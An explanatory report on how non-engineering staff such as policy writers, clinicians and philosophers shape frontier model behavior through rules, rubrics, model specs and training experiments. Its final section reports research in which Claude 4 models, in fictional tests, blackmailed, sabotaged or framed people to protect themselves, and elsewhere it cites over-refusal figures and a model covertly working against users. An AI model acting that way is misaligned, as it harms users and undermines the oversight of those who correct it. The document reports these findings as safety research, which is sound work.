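# What non-engineering staff measurably change in how frontier AI models behave

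## Who these workers are and how their work reaches a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, including those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Engineers and researchers build them, but much of how they respond to people starts with someone who writes no code, such as a psychologist who drafts a better reply to a user in distress, or a former social media policy manager who decides where to draw the line between teaching chemistry and explaining how to make a weapon. Non-engineering staff are the employees, advisers and contractors who shape a model without writing code, through rules, judgments or expert knowledge.

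AI companies clearly use non-engineering staff, but it is harder to tell whether the models would behave differently without them, because a clinician's advice, for example, passes through other people and several layers of software before it affects what a user sees.

### The three groups

Trust and safety is the profession that writes and enforces rules against abuse and harm on online services. Its practitioners work at large platforms and small startups, with no set career path or shared discipline, according to *What We Do*, a page by the Trust & Safety Professional Association. Most do something other than content moderation, the post-by-post review that outsiders tend to picture, according to Shulruff and Menking (2026) in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. They interviewed 47 current and former professionals, nearly three quarters of whom had ten or more years'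 experience. Of the 27 who mentioned their studies, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. Shulruff and Menking found interviewees through events and personal referrals, so the figures indicate the mix of backgrounds but not its true proportions. Ryn Linthicum, who heads user well-being policy at Anthropic, has a master's degree in clinical psychology and previously led TikTok's global policy team for mental health, according to ASU+GSV Summit's profile page, *Ryn Linthicum*.

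A trust and safety analyst at an AI company spends much of the week adjusting systems already in use. Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, User Well-being* lists work on detection systems, queues of conversations awaiting human review, and new ways of stepping in when a user seems at risk. The analyst also turns clinicians' guidance into changes in what the company detects and how it responds.

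Policy writers draft and revise model policy, the written rules for how a model should respond (as distinct from public policy and law). They often write taxonomies, which are detailed guides that sort conversations into types and describe good and bad responses to each. According to OpenAI's advertisement for a *Model Policy Manager* specializing in chemical and biological risk, the taxonomies are used for training data, evaluation benchmarks and safety monitoring. The holder also consults biosecurity experts and works with engineers to put the policy into practice. Anthropic's advertisement for a similar post on mental health, *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, also includes designing tests and reviewing flagged content, and the company prefers candidates with an advanced degree in a clinical field. These advertisements show what the companies want from the posts, but they aren't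 evidence of what anyone in them has achieved.

The third group is domain experts, who have professional training in a field such as medicine or law. Some work as annotators, whom companies pay to write, compare or score model responses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys who do this. Mercor, one supplier of these workers, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them." On one Mercor project, where a single task took hours, several hundred people invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal.

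Other experts advise AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had recently helped with the company's mental health research. They wrote ideal responses, analyzed and rated the models' responses, and commented on OpenAI's general approach.

Each of these groups overlaps with engineering. More and more AI labs hire philosophers, according to NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), and some of those philosophers sit on technical teams. One of them, Amanda Askell, is a lead author of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of the values and conduct it trains Claude towards. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes her as a member of the technical staff. Rozenshtein, Frazier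 and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the constitution in training on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. The byline of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also includes the technical researchers Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, along with "several Claude models."

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and dozens of people have written parts of it, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). Trust and safety teams also have their own engineers. On Anthropic's Safeguards team, for example, engineers work alongside policy and enforcement specialists, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025).

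It makes more sense to classify contributions by the type of work than by the contributor's job title. A paragraph on white lies is a non-engineering contribution even if an engineer writes it. However, companies usually credit whole teams, so outsiders can rarely tell engineering contributions from non-engineering ones.

### From example responses to release tests

A model first learns from a large body of general text. The training that follows, called post-training, sets its manner and limits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT.

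The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Engineers take a large set of prompts, each paired with an ideal response, and adjust the model to produce similar responses. People write some of the ideal responses, and existing models write others. A psychologist can write a response directly, and a policy writer can write instructions for a model to draft ten thousand of them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, called a reward signal, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines many signals, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the Model Spec and pleases users. Annotators supply a signal when they pick the better of two answers. Written rules can inform their choices. OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024 partly to guide the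 researchers and trainers who do this work.

How much each signal counts matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose, to simplify, that the total reward is a weighted sum of two scores between 0 and 1, one from a clinician's criteria and one from user approval:

total reward = (weight on clinical score × clinical score) + (weight on approval × approval)

A frank reply scores 0.9 with the clinician and 0.4 with users, while a soothing one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the clinician's score has a weight of 0.7 and the users' score a weight of 0.3, the frank reply wins by 0.75 to 0.62. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, it loses by 0.60 to 0.74, and training pushes the model towards the soothing reply even though the clinician's judgment is the same. A similar shift probably contributed to the April 2025 update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI believes that its changes,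 including a new signal from user feedback, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Reinforcement learning produces far more responses than people can read, so companies leave much of the scoring to graders, which are models or programs that score responses against a list of written criteria called a rubric. Domain experts are in demand to write rubrics because, as 凤凰网 explains, a computer can check whether software runs but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such tests, the outlet reports. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher by training and the constitution's other lead author, told an audience at Yale Law School that a company can give a model a document like the constitution as instructions, but that the document's more important use is in creating and grading training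 data.

Experts sometimes disagree about what to reward. When clinicians scored the same mental health responses for OpenAI, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. A grader has to give one score, so someone must decide whose judgment that score should reflect.

Non-engineers also work on layers outside the trained model. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before the user's message. A policy writer can draft a line of it that takes effect without new training. Another is the classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks certain inputs or outputs. Non-engineers define what it should catch and review what it flags or blocks. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation.

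OpenAI described several kinds of tests it runs before a release: automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the new model, and a trial with a small number of users. Experts can write the scenarios and judge the answers. Outside specialists also take part in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm. The people who write a test can use it to stop a release only if a bad result is launch-blocking, meaning that company rules halt the release until someone resolves the problem.

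### One rule from draft to response

Under a hypothetical rule, when a user talks about wanting to hurt themselves, the model should respond to what they said, ask whether they are in immediate danger, mention a crisis line in their country, and stay in the conversation. It should not describe methods of self-harm.

The rule begins when a trust and safety analyst reading flagged conversations notices that the model tends to give a phone number and drop the subject. A policy writer drafts the rule and immediately finds that it doesn't fit some users, such as a novelist with a suicidal character or a father worried about his daughter. Both cases also arise in practice, and Anthropic's written protocol on suicide and self-harm covers fiction on these themes and users who want to help someone else. The writer sorts the cases into categories and shows them to a group of clinicians, who object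 to half of them.

Between January and April 2024, OpenAI held 19 online workshops with nine mental health experts. Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed the workshops and described them in *PolicyPad* (2025). The experts sorted example queries under labels and argued over which labels to merge. Later they drafted rules for the model, edited them in a shared spreadsheet and voted on them.

In the invented case, the clinicians write two hundred ideal replies, including one that helps the novelist with her chapter, and engineers fine-tune the model on them. The policy writer turns the rule into a rubric, which a grader applies during reinforcement learning. A reply earns a point for asking about immediate danger and loses one for reciting phone numbers before acknowledging what the user said.

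The new model then does well on single messages and worse in long conversations. Anthropic reports the same gap in a post on protecting users' well-being. Its Opus 4.5 model, released in November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations, which varied in severity. The two tests differ in more than length, so drift may not explain the whole gap, but the results are still a good reason for the policy writer to ask for long conversations in both the training data and the tests.

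Risk can also build up over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can now draw on short notes about earlier warning signs. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on choices that look like technical settings, including when the system should create a note, how much of the past it should consider and for how long.

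A sentence in the system prompt and a classifier that displays a banner with a crisis line complete the invented rule. (Claude's website has such a banner. ThroughLine, which specializes in online crisis support, provides the contacts from a network that covers more than 170 countries.) Some weeks after release, a user writes that she no longer sees the point of anything. The model asks whether she is safe, and the banner appears.

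It is only partly clear how much of this came from the rule. The phone number came from the classifier and a partner's directory. The question about safety could have come from the clinicians' replies, the rubric, the system prompt, or the general text the model learned from before any of these existed. Companies can narrow this down by testing the model with one of these sources removed. Anthropic, for example, runs its self-harm tests without the system prompt to see what the model tends to do by itself.

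### What it takes to show influence

Anyone who wants to show that non-engineering staff changed a model's behavior has to establish four things:

1. The input: someone gave the advice, rule or judgment.
2. The artefact: a dataset, rubric, system prompt, classifier or other part of the training or product changed because of it.
3. The behavior: the deployed model came to respond differently.
4. The counterfactual: the behavior would not have changed without the input.

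A claim can fail between any two of these. A company may ignore the advice it hears, or act on it without changing the model. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information, then added a banner that sent users to authoritative sources. The experts' work improved the product for users, but the banner did not change Claude's answers.

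A new rule also doesn't guarantee new behavior. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and lists several reasons why its models depart from it. Training may not yet reflect the latest text or may accidentally teach the opposite, and a model that gives the right answers in training may still behave incorrectly in situations that training didn't cover.

The hardest thing to establish is how the model would have behaved without these workers, because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways at once. A company that took a clinician's advice might also have made the same change a month later because users complained.

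The available kinds of evidence differ in how far they go:

| Kind of evidence | Input | Artefact | Behavior | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiments | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | In the experimental model, seldom in a deployed one | Yes, given a control model |
| Before-and-after measurements | Usually on the company's word | Usually on the company's word | Yes | No, if other things changed too |
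| Safety reports | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes, after a retest | Rarely |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes, but change only if repeated | No |
| Observation and interviews | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Only as participants' opinion |
| Case reports | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Occasionally, when a company reverses a decision |

Only training experiments regularly establish how a model would have behaved if one thing had been different. Researchers train or instruct two copies of a model in ways that differ in one respect, such as the wording of a rule, and compare the results. But the copies are often small, and the findings may not carry over to a product with hundreds of millions of users and a dozen competing reward signals.

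Audits of a deployed model can show that it behaves as a written rule requires, but not that the rule caused the behavior, because the model may have behaved that way before anyone wrote the rule. OpenAI says its Model Spec in many ways describes how its models already act.

A company could gather most of the missing evidence itself by training two versions of a model, one with the clinicians' data and one without, and giving each to a share of its users. OpenAI already tests new models on small groups before release, so such an experiment is feasible. For a rule on self-harm, though, the company would knowingly give some people in crisis the version that the clinicians thought was worse.

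## How they joined model development

### From social media to AI companies

Trust and safety developed at social media companies, which had to decide what millions of people could post. By the mid-2010s, the largest of these companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. The employees had backgrounds in law, social science, engineering and law enforcement. A former policy expert at Twitter and the streaming site Twitch, writing in CJR, describes these departments as quietly governing people's daily interactions online. The field later gained conferences, a journal and a professional association with more than 2,000 members.

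Dave Willner moved from this industry to AI early. He started at Facebook in 2008 helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile page, *Dave Willner*. From 2015 he built the team that wrote community rules at Airbnb. He left in 2021, consulted for OpenAI, and became its first head of trust and safety. He took that post in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, and resigned in July 2023 because of the job's demands on his family life, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down*.

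Meanwhile, social media companies were cutting the kind of job that Willner had helped to invent. By February 2023 they had eliminated hundreds of content moderation jobs, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams* (2023). Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* attributes the retreat partly to Elon Musk, who made deep cuts to content moderation at X (formerly Twitter), and to Mark Zuckerberg, who followed more cautiously at Meta. The layoffs probably made experienced people easier to hire, but they can't explain the first moves, since Willner had already been at OpenAI for a year. OpenAI was still looking for the same background in an advertisement for a trust and safety analyst online in April 2025, which asked for at least five years in the field or a related one, including hands-on content moderation.

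Their old methods carried over only in part. The field long worked by reacting to harm, for example by removing posts that users flagged, but it is now moving towards building safety into a system's design, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots make the old approach harder to sustain. On a social network, a moderator can see how fast a post is spreading or notice many accounts acting together. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay on moderating AI products, points out that these signals largely disappear with chatbots, because most conversations have one user and one AI. AI companies can still look for coordinated abuse across accounts, but they depend much more on the text itself.

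The company's own model also writes half of that text. A moderator can take down a stranger's post after it appears, but a rule about a model's replies works best if it takes effect before the model writes anything, so the people who write such rules need a way to influence training.

### OpenAI's teams and their place in the company

Most of the known chronology concerns OpenAI, because reporters have repeatedly obtained its internal memos. Its policy writers work in Model Policy, a team that Andrea Vallone founded within a larger group called Safety Systems. Vallone spent three years at the company and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and its reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that Vallone was due to leave at the end of 2025, so the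 team can't have started much before the end of 2022.

A separate team, Model Behavior, shaped how the models interact with people. Joanne Jang founded it, and by August 2025 it had roughly 14 members. News reports call the members of both teams researchers, although much of what they produced was written rules.

Anthropic also divides such work between its Safeguards team and its technical staff. Vallone moved to Anthropic in January 2026 to join its alignment team, which studies the risks that AI models pose.

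OpenAI has moved both of its rule-writing teams closer to the people who train models. In August 2025 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that Model Behavior would join Post Training, a larger research group, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. In July 2026 Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

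Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because a policy writer who works beside the training team has a better chance of getting a rule into the reward signal but may find it harder to stop a launch that the head of the same department wants.

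OpenAI has also closed or reorganized several teams whose work bordered on model policy. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered the two most recent cases.

| Team | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of future AI far more capable than people | Announced in 2023; OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left |
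| AGI Readiness | Preparation for human-level AI | Ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | Began in September 2024; OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Began in December 2023; the Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke it up in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |

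Preparedness matters most to policy writers because it assessed some of the dangers that Model Policy writes rules about, such as biological weapons. Several senior staff also left around the time of the reorganization. One was Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### What the job notices asked for

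OpenAI has advertised for a Model Policy Manager several times, and the wording has changed. The oldest available notice was at least six months old in July 2025, so it dates from January of that year or earlier. A version with a new description of the team was online in February 2026. By August, there was a third version with the same team description, but it was for a specialist in chemical and biological risk.

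| | Written by January 2025 | Online in February 2026 | Online in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's focus | Misinformation, health, values and cultural norms | Catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety, multimodal safety (images and sound as well as text) | As in February |
| The post | General | General | Chemical and biological risk |
| Background wanted | AI, technology policy or law, linguistics, moral reasoning | Research on language models and AI, technology policy, moral reasoning | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity, plus experience similar to February's |
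| Uses of the taxonomies | Collecting data, building classifiers | Collecting data, shaping model behavior, monitoring | Training data, evaluation benchmarks, monitoring |

The second version of the job description dropped misinformation and cultural norms and narrowed health to mental health. The post's stated purpose changed from making sure the technology benefited all people to making sure it did not create harm. The new version also removed law and linguistics from the list of useful backgrounds and added experience of research on language models. For the chemical and biological post, which pays $207,000 to $295,000 plus equity, OpenAI looks for someone who already knows the science.

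The notices also reflect a change in where policy enters a model. In the first, candidates had to understand the difficulties of enforcing a policy through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to annotators' preferences. A year later, they had to understand how to turn policy into behavior "across the full training stack." In both general notices, the job was inside the research teams and included helping to set safety priorities for new launches.

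OpenAI didn't explain the change in remit. It came as some users, including teenagers, killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, several families sued, and the US Senate held hearings. Vallone spent that year leading OpenAI's research on how models should respond to emotional dependency and signs of mental distress. The deaths, lawsuits and hearings probably explain the new emphasis on mental health and teenagers, but they don't explain the inclusion of catastrophic risk. The team may well have kept working on misinformation without saying so publicly.

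### From labelling instructions to published documents

Before AI companies published rules for their models, they conveyed those rules mainly through people they hired to compare the models' answers. OpenAI's labelers did this work for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's 2022 forerunner. Jason Wolfe, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, says in the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) that the policy implicit in such comparisons is hard to read from the data, and that a company that changes its mind has to collect the data again.

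Suppose labelers had compared 50,000 pairs of answers under an instruction that allowed kind white lies. If the company later decided to forbid them, it could rewrite the instruction in a minute, but the judgments would still reflect the old rule. Someone would have to find the affected pairs or pay for new ones. As Wolfe remembers it, OpenAI's rules may once have permitted white lies, but they no longer do. Before joining OpenAI, Wolfe worked on conversational AI at another company and argued in a job talk that models should eventually learn from something like an employee handbook.

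Anthropic published a document of this kind, its first constitution, in May 2023. It was a list of standalone principles, according to VICE. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) explains that Claude had trouble applying these principles to situations they didn't mention. In January 2026, the company replaced the list with a much longer text that gives reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. The new constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5, according to Willison (2026).

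Philosophers wrote most of Claude's constitution. Askell, whom VICE calls Claude's in-house philosopher, is the primary author, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and helped revise all of it. Olah, Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also contributed. The acknowledgments list 15 outside reviewers, and Willison noticed that two of them are Catholic clergymen. Brendan McGuire, a pastor in Los Altos, California, has a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop, has a background in moral theology. Their listing is evidence that Anthropic asked for their views, but outsiders can't tell from it which sentences changed as a result.

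OpenAI's Model Spec had more technical origins. Jang and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its post-training work, started the project in 2024. Wolfe joined soon afterwards and helped write the first version. None of the three came to it from OpenAI's trust and safety team, but the draft that OpenAI published in May 2024 drew on documents already in use inside the company and on advice from domain experts. Much of the writing since then has been what OpenAI calls "translation" of existing work on behavior, safety and policy into simpler, more consistent text, so the Model Spec can include a policy writer's rule without naming the writer.

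The first draft had broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviors, with examples of good and bad replies. In one example, a user reports getting dizzy on standing up. The good reply describes the usual cause, lists some others and explains when to see a doctor, while the bad reply gives a flat diagnosis. The draft was intended partly for AI trainers and was still close to a set of labelling instructions.

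In February 2025 OpenAI issued a major revision of its Model Spec and gave up its copyright so that anyone could reuse the text. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behavior and proposed rules in pilot studies, and their comments led to some of the changes. The company also began to test how well its models followed the document, using prompts that models helped write and human experts reviewed. Its newer models did significantly better than its best system of May 2024. OpenAI attributed most of the gain to better training but acknowledged that changes in the rules might explain some of it.

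Disagreement was also one reason for the revision. Under the 2024 draft, the model by default should not try to change anyone's mind. In the draft's example, the ideal reply to a user who insists that the Earth is flat was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. The 2025 version had a section called "Seek the truth together," under which the model should offer critical feedback, which users had asked for.

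Early versions had a strong rule that a developer's instructions to the model were confidential, since a business may not want its chatbot to reveal them. Wolfe says that in controlled tests, a model that had to obey the developer's instructions and keep them secret might covertly work against the user. OpenAI then put honesty above confidentiality. It has since added rules for images and sound, for AI agents and, in December 2025, for users under 18.

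A group from across the company approves the final text of each revision of the Model Spec, and policy, legal and communications staff are among those who comment. Wolfe says that researchers often change the training first and then check that the document still describes what the company intends. The date a rule appears in the document is therefore an unreliable guide to when the model's behavior changed, and even less reliable as a guide to whose idea the change was.

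OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026, this time around five values. The model should serve what people intend, limit harm, tell the truth and be open about what it does, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision adds guidance on using context, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI dropped most of the detailed advice on style, and the model's style will now adapt to what people prefer.

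Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. At least on paper, one change weakened the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions. The principle used to have the highest level of authority, which users can't override, but now they can override it. Mowshowitz also objected that "love humanity" and "be curious," which were removed along with the style advice, were never matters of style.

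Both companies now explain their latest revisions in much the same way, saying that a list of instructions can't cover every case. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the documents have become less alike, because OpenAI's still consists of rules for action while Anthropic's describes a character. Neither approach eliminates detailed policy writing. OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves out some of its internal policy distinctions, and the taxonomies mentioned in its job notices are unpublished company documents.

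By November 2026, other companies around the world had begun to publish such documents, though there was little independent guidance on how to write one, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

### Paid specialists and standing panels

The people who judge answers changed along with the rules. Early labelers needed care and clear instructions, but not professional training. As models improved, that stopped being enough in subjects such as law and medicine, where a layperson can't reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one. There is a trace of this change in OpenAI's job notices. The oldest required the policy writer to produce taxonomies that lay people, AI researchers and AI models could all use immediately, while the later ones don't mention lay people.

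Companies such as Mercor began supplying the specialists. At the top advertised rate for attorneys, $400 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $1,200. That is a lot to pay for one opinion on one pair of answers, but it is easier to justify for a rubric, which software can use to score every answer the model tries during training. The high price of expert time is thus one reason to have experts write criteria rather than score answers themselves.

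AI companies also began to consult experts who weren't annotators, at first for particular projects. OpenAI, for example, had outside specialists test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. By October 2025 OpenAI had two standing groups, its network of physicians and psychologists and a much smaller council, which it announced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council's members include Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor who studies online technology and mental health, David Mohr, who directs a university center on technology-based treatment, and Robert Ross, a former pediatrician who ran a health foundation.

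OpenAI had consulted many of the members informally earlier in 2025, while it was developing parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the notice to parents, but that specific change did not involve anything ChatGPT says to the teenager.

The council meets regularly to discuss questions such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations, and OpenAI says it remains responsible for the decisions. For ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI works with a smaller group of clinicians and researchers from the physician network, who help shape its policies and test how the model responds.

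## Experiments that change the written rules

Since 2022, AI companies and outside researchers have run several experiments on whether written rules change a model's behavior. Most also changed who scored the answers or how the model learned from them, which makes it harder to attribute changes in behavior to the rules.

### Sixteen principles and a model to apply them

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them in two stages.

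In the first stage, self-critique, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. After each answer, they picked a principle at random and told the model to criticize the answer in light of it, then revise it. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model first suggested an app. It then criticized that answer for helping someone invade a neighbor's privacy, and its revised answer advised against the plan. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 requests, then fine-tuned a new model on the revised answers.

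In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose between them according to one of the principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The researchers trained a preference model on these choices to predict the better answer and supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning. People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

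Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at a time and picked the better reply. At any given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on the principles less harmful than those trained on human labels. The older models often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that," while the new ones almost never did and usually explained their objection.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because the experiment also replaced human labelers with a model and the instructions to crowdworkers had changed. The workers whose choices trained the older models had to pick the more harmless answer, which could be a refusal to discuss anything. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This change probably accounts for some of the older models' lower scores, which suggests that a sentence of guidance can matter a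 lot.

Bai and colleagues also varied the principles slightly. Using more principles made no clear difference to how harmless the revised answers were. With too much training, the models became preachy, and some ended their replies to offensive questions by assuring the user that they were valued. When the researchers reworded the principles to discourage accusatory or overwrought answers, the tone seemed to improve, but they judged this by reading samples and gave no figure. They called their choice of principles ad hoc and thought a wider group should rewrite them.

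### Detailed rules in the reward

A principle that tells a model to choose the less harmful answer leaves harm open to the model's interpretation. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued that a company with a product on the market needs much more detailed rules about which requests to refuse and how a refusal should sound. One co-author, Andrea Vallone, founded OpenAI's Model Policy team.

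The method starts from two documents of the kind policy writers produce. The first is a taxonomy of unsafe requests, and the second sets out how the model should respond to each type. Under the experiment's example policy, the model should refuse a request for malware briefly and without a lecture. If someone asks for a painless way to die, it should reply with empathy and not describe methods. It should agree to write a story in which a character dies by suicide.

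The researchers broke the policy down into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental." A grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the estimates go into the reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

Suppose that "is judgmental" has a weight of −2. If the grader assigns a 90% probability that a reply is judgmental, the reply loses 1.8 points. In their main experiment, the researchers used a program they had written, rather than choosing by hand, to find weights that would rank an ideal reply above a clumsy one, and a clumsy one above a reply with forbidden content.

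They then compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first had no safety training. The second learned from safety labels by annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months. The third learned from the rule-based rewards, for which the researchers had labeled only 518 replies themselves. Researchers who knew the policies well judged the models' replies without knowing which model had written each one.

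| Safety training | Replies free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is an average that drops when either of the two percentages is low. Compared with no safety training, the rules cut the share of replies with forbidden content from 6.4% to 2.7%, while needless refusals rose from 1.9% to 3.0%. The model trained on human labels produced no forbidden content but refused 15.3% of safe requests. These results come from a small sample of 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal. The benefit of the rules was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, where an automated grader found 69% of replies acceptable without safety training, 96% with the rules and 99.8% with human labels.

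The first and third rows of the table are good evidence that a policy can change a model's behavior when engineers build it into the reward. The annotators and the grader worked from the same policies, so the second and third rows differ in how the policy reached the model. The same text from a policy writer could produce a model that refuses one safe request in seven or one in 33, depending on a choice that engineers usually make.

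The grader also has to apply the rules accurately. The largest grader that Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%. With a capable grader, written rules can partly make up for old data, so a company that changes its policy may not have to collect all its labels again. When the researchers added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the resulting model became safer and refused fewer harmless requests.

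Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy, and said that writing a good one was outside the paper's scope.

### Models that learn the policy itself

Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards train a model on examples and scores without teaching it the text of the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text directly. It relies on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

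1. Engineers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt, and the model reasons about a request with the policy in view.
3. They delete the policy from the prompt, keep the best examples and fine-tune the model on them. The model has to produce the same reasoning without the text in front of it, so it learns to recall the policy.
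4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that can see the policy scores the answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how a porn site can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and declines.

This method gives policy writers their most direct influence on training, because the model learns to reason partly from their sentences. The published evidence for it is weaker than for rule-based rewards. OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. But o1 differed from those models in many ways, including its ability to reason at length, which might have improved its judgment under any policy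 or none. Comparing o1 with a second version trained the same way but without the policy text would settle this.

OpenAI has since extended the method by adding safe-completion training for GPT-5. This training teaches the model to help as fully as it can within safety limits, including when a request could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

### Documents, stories and reasons

By 2026, researchers were also teaching models about their rules earlier, by training them on documents that resemble ordinary text before teaching them to hold a conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this and related methods to fix a problem seen in fictional tests, where Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known scenario, an AI with access to a company's email learns that the engineer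 about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then regenerated the examples with a short paragraph added to the system prompt, and removed that paragraph before training. They tried paragraphs on honesty, openness, respect for rules, deference to people, uncertainty, and what to do about an unjust rule. The most effective one combined several of these themes. Training on the examples generated with it brought the rate down to about 3%, which accounted for most of the total reduction. The assistant had behaved well in the earlier examples too, but in the new ones it was more likely to explain its ethical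 reasons.

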